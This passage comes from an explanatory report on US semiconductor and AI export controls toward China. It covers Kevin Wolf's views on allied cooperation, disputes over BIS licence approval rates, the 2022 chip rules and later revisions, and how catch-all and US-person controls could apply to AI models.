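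The United States acted alone when it imposed chip controls on China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment the following summer, which suggests that acting first can help persuade allies to follow. But neither country copied the American controls on services or on unlisted goods, so their companies could still make sales that American companies could not. In August 2023, Wolf said the effort still fell short and more nations needed to join, according to Akin's *Kevin Wolf Quoted on Need for Trade Alliance to Control Exports* (2023).

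By spring 2024, Britain, France, Spain and Japan had each adopted controls on items such as quantum computers. Wassenaar members would probably have agreed to these controls if not for Russia. Wolf welcomed this "Wassenaar Minus One" approach and acknowledged that it might be easier for allies than a new formal regime.

The allies' interest in the Chinese market is a harder problem for him, and much of the evidence for it comes from his own testimony. He reported hearing at conferences, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Many in his audiences assumed that the controls were disguised industrial policy, which he denied, citing his work as counsel to many American companies. Others understood the security case but kept quiet because unilateral American controls gave their own companies an advantage. Some said that no ally would ever match the full American controls because the Chinese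 market was too large. Wolf also recognised that allies are more exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States is.

Wolf replies that China's military progress threatens allied forces too, and that allied defence ministries should weigh the question alongside trade ministries, as the Pentagon does in Washington. This argument may persuade governments that already fear China's armed forces. It is less persuasive to a country far from any likely conflict, and an ally that gains sales while the United States holds back has a reason to reject it. Wolf admitted that, apart from a few officials in close allied countries, most people he met abroad did not accept the need for the new controls. He called his recommendations "naïvely optimistic" but said that all the alternatives were worse.

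### The dispute over licence approvals

The May 2023 House hearing was mostly about whether BIS enforced the controls it already had. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans* reports that Brian Mast, the subcommittee's chairman, said BIS had in six months approved licences worth $60 billion for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and $40 billion for the chipmaker SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official, testified that BIS approved applications unless it had specific signs of diversion.

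Nikakhtar argued that the low number of refusals was alarming. Many exports to allies need no individual licence, so the applications that reach BIS should be the sensitive ones, yet BIS denied under 2 percent of them. She wanted BIS to presume denial for all sensitive technology going to China, which she called "very drastic" but justified. She also wanted to reverse the reforms of 2009–2016, which she said had helped technology reach adversaries. The House majority made a similar recommendation for China. It noted that American officials had checked how buyers there used their goods an average of 55 times a year, against about 4,000 active licences.

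Wolf replied that approval rates will always be high, because companies rarely spend money on applications they expect to lose. Hardly anyone applies to sell military or satellite equipment to China, for example, so the statistics include few such refusals. He said the State Department's approval rate for arms exports is high for the same reason. A rate below 90 percent, together with more applications returned without a decision, would suggest to him that officials were being stricter than the written rules require.

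The approval rate also depends on whether returned applications are counted. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule* reported that speakers at the hearing kept citing a rate of 98 percent. Nikakhtar's table shows that in 2021 BIS approved 86 percent of all applications, denied 1.7 percent and returned the other 12.3 percent without action. Leaving out the returned applications gives 98 percent. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that the government approved 69.9 percent of applications for China in fiscal 2022 and denied or returned the rest. By Wolf's measure, that looks stricter than the written policy. But Nikakhtar warned that a returned application is not always a refusal, and that some exporters go ahead with the sale.

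Wolf is right that an approval rate cannot show that BIS is lax, but it cannot show that BIS is careful either. If buyers in China divert goods after delivery, officials will learn little about it from a well-prepared application and will not catch much of it with 55 checks a year. Wolf took this risk seriously and asked for a public report on how China's security laws affect the US government's ability to assess diversion.

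He also objected to calling a licence a "waiver". He said a licence requirement always covers more sales than the government intends to refuse, because the government wants to examine a sale before deciding. If it meant to refuse every sale, it would impose an embargo. In his view, an approved licence is therefore consistent with US policy, and critics who dislike the result should ask the government to change the regulations.

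This argument is convincing where the rules call for case-by-case review, but less so where they presume denial, as they do for many companies on the Entity List. The House majority found that BIS denied only 8 percent of applications involving listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022, and proposed defining a presumption of denial as refusal in essentially every case. But Nikakhtar told the hearing that 81 percent of the listed Chinese companies were under case-by-case review. If so, most of the approvals she objected to followed from the written policy, as Wolf said, and her remedy, changing the rules, was the one he recommended to critics.

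Licensing can also tighten without any new rule. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that by September 2025 approvals at Commerce had stopped and tens of thousands of applications were stuck.

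## Chip controls and AI: what Wolf has argued, and how the rules have changed (2019–2026)

The chip controls on China began in 2019, when the Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In August 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover otherwise uncontrolled foreign goods bound for Huawei. Wolf said in his 2024 testimony that this idea became the defining characteristic of the later major controls on foreign-made goods for China and Russia.

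The foreign direct product rule depends on how a factory made a product, unlike the 25 percent test for American content. A Taiwanese chip with no American parts can need a US licence because the factory used an American machine to make it.

### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting particular companies to restricting a whole country. Akin's *ChinaTalk Podcast Features Kevin Wolf on New Tech Export Controls* (2022) quotes Wolf calling the new rules "a transformational and fundamental shift in the definition of national security". In the interview, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, he said that nothing in the rule pointed to a purely economic motive.

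He later summarised the policy as an effort to stop or delay the development and production of four things in China. Writing with Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, he explained the details in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). Without a licence:

- Americans may not help factories in China make advanced chips. For processors, the limit is the 16/14-nanometre generation or anything newer; for memory, it is 128 layers or more in flash chips and 18 nanometres or less in DRAM.
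- American manufacturers, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, may not ship certain tools for making advanced processors. Nobody may send American goods to China for building chipmaking equipment of any kind.
- Nobody may supply China with leading graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models.
- Foreign goods made with US technology or equipment may not go into Chinese supercomputers, or to any of 28 companies that had provided high-performance computing support to China's military.

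The GPU restriction relied on the foreign direct product rule because factories outside the United States make these chips and no other country controlled their export. Every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so every such GPU in the world came under US jurisdiction. BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications to send them to China.

These restrictions follow the missile example that Wolf uses with foreign audiences. GPUs are part of the chain because a modern missile may need AI to react faster. He describes the policy as controlling "the thing to make the thing to make the thing". The rule did not add controls on chips designed for weapons, because the United States had banned their export to China for decades. Except for the part covering the 28 companies, the rule applied to all customers in China, whereas the 2015 listing covered only particular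 supercomputing centres. Wolf told the commission that the Biden administration had decided that China's ability to make these items was itself a security threat.

Rasser and Wolf called the limits on Americans servicing chipmaking machines a "quiet masterstroke". The machines need constant maintenance, so withdrawing the people who service them hurts production lines that are already running. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and Naura, a Chinese equipment company, took American staff off such work soon after BIS announced the rule. But engineers who were neither US citizens nor US residents could do the same work for a Japanese or Dutch company.

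BIS based the service controls on an unusual legal ground, its existing power to restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could amount to such support. Rasser and Wolf doubted that allies would use their own laws this way.

### Whether to act in 2022

Rasser and Wolf thought the administration was right to act when it did, although it had no agreement with Japan or the Netherlands. One objection was that the United States would have had more leverage if it had waited. The computing power needed for the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a later cutoff might do more damage because Chinese developers would need more chips.

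They replied that nobody could reliably forecast China's progress, and that researchers were looking for ways to train models with less computing power. Chinese developers could also rent computers abroad. Neither American nor allied controls stopped a company from selling computing services to China unless it knew the work was for weapons of mass destruction. These points weaken the case for waiting, but also the case for chip controls, since more efficient training methods and rented computers would help China get around a ban whenever it started.

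Another objection was that the controls would push China to build its own industry. Rasser and Wolf pointed out that China had missed the targets it set in 2015 and still lacked equipment and skilled people. They gave more weight to the possibility that foreign companies would remove American technology from their products, and said the administration had taken a calculated risk. By 2024 Wolf was hearing at conferences abroad that the publicity around the controls had sped up China's own development of the technologies.

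They were also unsure whether BIS had set the chip limits correctly. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed about as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 BIS responded to such redesigns by greatly widening the range of controlled chips. It also required licences for shipments to countries in the Middle East and elsewhere through which chips might reach China, and for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. BIS added Chinese GPU developers to the Entity List as well.

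BIS kept expanding the controls until the end of the Biden administration, issuing four more far-reaching updates in the final months, according to *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025). The December 2024 update covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate that market. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to reach the Korean companies' sales to China, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains.

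### Two assessments from 2024

Wolf told the commission in May 2024 that he based his view of the controls' results on "anecdotes and impressions". He expected the controls on chipmaking equipment that Japan and the Netherlands had joined to be "quite effective at delaying and disrupting" China's production of advanced chips. These controls had only begun to have an effect the year before, because the allied governments had allowed grace periods. He thought the controls under the foreign direct product rule were also working well, as long as manufacturers needed American tools.

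Wolf was more pessimistic about the controls on unlisted goods, Entity List companies and services, which no ally had copied. He said they had disrupted Chinese production but were "quickly becoming ineffective" because foreign suppliers faced no similar rules at home. He had the impression that American companies were already losing jobs to these competitors, though he had little data he could share. He suggested that the commission collect such data from companies in confidence.

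Wolf also worried that the rules were too complex. BIS had written ten foreign direct product rules by then, and he said ordinary people, whom he called "muggles", needed to be able to understand the regulations. He suggested, for discussion, presuming that US controls apply to any item containing a semiconductor if it is headed for a use, user or destination prohibited by those rules. Exporters and investigators would then no longer need evidence of how a factory had made each chip.

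Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, testified on the same panel and was more positive. In *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), he wrote that the chip controls had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy", with clear aims and a focus on products that China could not readily make. He thought restricting the whole country was better than restricting named companies, since goods could easily pass from one Chinese firm to another. He also saw the repeated revisions as a strength, because officials could start with narrower rules and close gaps as they found them.

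Harrell knew that allies had not joined the restrictions on services, but he considered the diplomacy broadly successful and argued that allied governments sometimes cannot act until the United States has. Wolf also accepted acting first in some cases, so they differed mainly over what to do about allies that did not follow. Wolf wanted a full-time envoy to persuade them, while Harrell suggested authorising sanctions against companies in non-participating countries that sold advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Sanctions might close the gap in controls faster, but they would also reinforce the suspicion Wolf met abroad that Washington was serving its own companies.

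Some of Harrell's evidence weakens Wolf's most favourable example. Trade data suggested that Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy equipment before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, so the grace periods Wolf mentioned probably reduced the controls' early impact. Harrell expected the benefit of this early buying to fade as companies used up their stocks. Neither witness had measurements of how far the controls had set China back, and both wanted the Commerce Department to do more economic analysis.

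### What existing law can do about AI

Wolf's most detailed public work on AI itself is an article he and Emily Weinstein wrote for CSET in 2023. Public debate had concentrated on lists of controlled items and companies, and they argued that people had overlooked the catch-all controls, which date from the early 1990s. Under these controls, exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know it will help someone develop, produce or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

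"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be put to a prohibited use. It also covers exporters who deliberately avoid finding out, like the companies that "self blind", which Wolf mentioned in his 2010 answers to the Senate. An exporter who notices something odd about a sale (a "red flag") must resolve the suspicion before going ahead.

In their missile example, a foreign company plans to send an American AI model to an organisation in another country. The model is not on the control list and the recipient is not on the Entity List. If the company knows that the recipient will use the model to develop a missile, it already needs a licence. If it does not know but BIS believes there is a risk, BIS can tell the company, orally or in writing, that the transaction requires a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. BIS can impose this requirement without first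 deciding which AI models belong on a list.

These controls work only if the model is subject to US export rules, and published software generally is not. For models that anyone can download, Wolf and Weinstein turned to US person controls, which restrict what American citizens, residents and companies do. In their example, an American already needs a licence to use an AI model to help develop a new biological weapon anywhere in the world, even if the model is foreign or open source. The controls cover "support", which includes making a shipment easier or performing a service that helps the project in any way, so the American need not have exported anything.

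Wolf and Weinstein said this approach avoids the First Amendment problem of "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens, because the law restricts the person's activity, not publication of the software. That distinction is clear when someone works in a weapons laboratory, but it may be harder to maintain when the only help is technical advice.

They also pointed to a power Congress gave BIS in December 2022 to control Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". The earlier statute had covered only military intelligence. They suggested using this power if officials could not define clear technical limits for dangerous AI systems. The Biden administration had not said how or when it would use the power. The ITAR already require Americans to get authorisation before using AI to help a foreigner develop a better weapon.

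The article lists three kinds of activity outside these laws. The first is developing AI, or another unlisted technology, when nobody knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction and BIS has not warned of one. A company that offers a general-purpose model to ordinary customers would usually fall into this category. It would probably also find red flags harder to spot than a seller of pressure gauges would, because it has far more customers.

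The second is work by foreigners outside the United States with foreign items that US law does not reach. If a foreign laboratory trained its own model without controlled American technology and gave it to a missile programme in its own country, these controls would not apply. The third is activity entirely inside the United States with no foreign participants, so export law would not stop an American company from building a dangerous system at home with American staff.

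Wolf and Weinstein opened by mentioning warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but their article is about weapons and the military and intelligence uses of AI. They proposed nothing on extinction risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of worldwide access to AI chips and the most advanced models, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS also warned exporters that the catch-all controls could apply to chips used for training AI models. But companies could still rent out computing power for ordinary AI development in China. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* noted that no US export control would restrict such cloud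 services once the rule was gone. Rasser and Wolf had described much the same gap in 2022.

That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain chips to China. Thea Kendler, who had held Wolf's old post under Biden, questioned whether the deal was legal, because ECRA forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application (Export Compliance Daily, *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). A later analysis in Lawfare argued that such payments break the law.

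In January 2026 BIS ended the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate proclamation that put a 25 percent tariff on imports of covered chips intended for customers outside the United States. On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

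The rule of 16 November 2026 adds Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to the countries for which chip exporters need licences, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). This is meant to keep Chinese customers from remotely using data centres in those countries. Taiwan may also begin restricting AI chips for all of China. TrendForce reports that Taiwan has broadly agreed to follow the American framework, but the details are still unsettled.

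A search found no statement by Wolf from 2025 or 2026 on the AI Diffusion Rule, the payments, H200 sales, remote access or controls on AI models. The latest comment it found is an interview with TaiwanPlus, apparently from December 2025. According to the programme's description, he explained how officials set technical limits for chips, using Nvidia's experience under Biden and Trump as an example, and discussed why recent deals with Beijing over rare earth minerals and the affiliates of companies on the Entity List were unprecedented. BIS had extended its restrictions to those affiliates in September 2025 and later suspended the rule. The suspension is due to last as long as the US-China trade truce, now extended to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export controls*.
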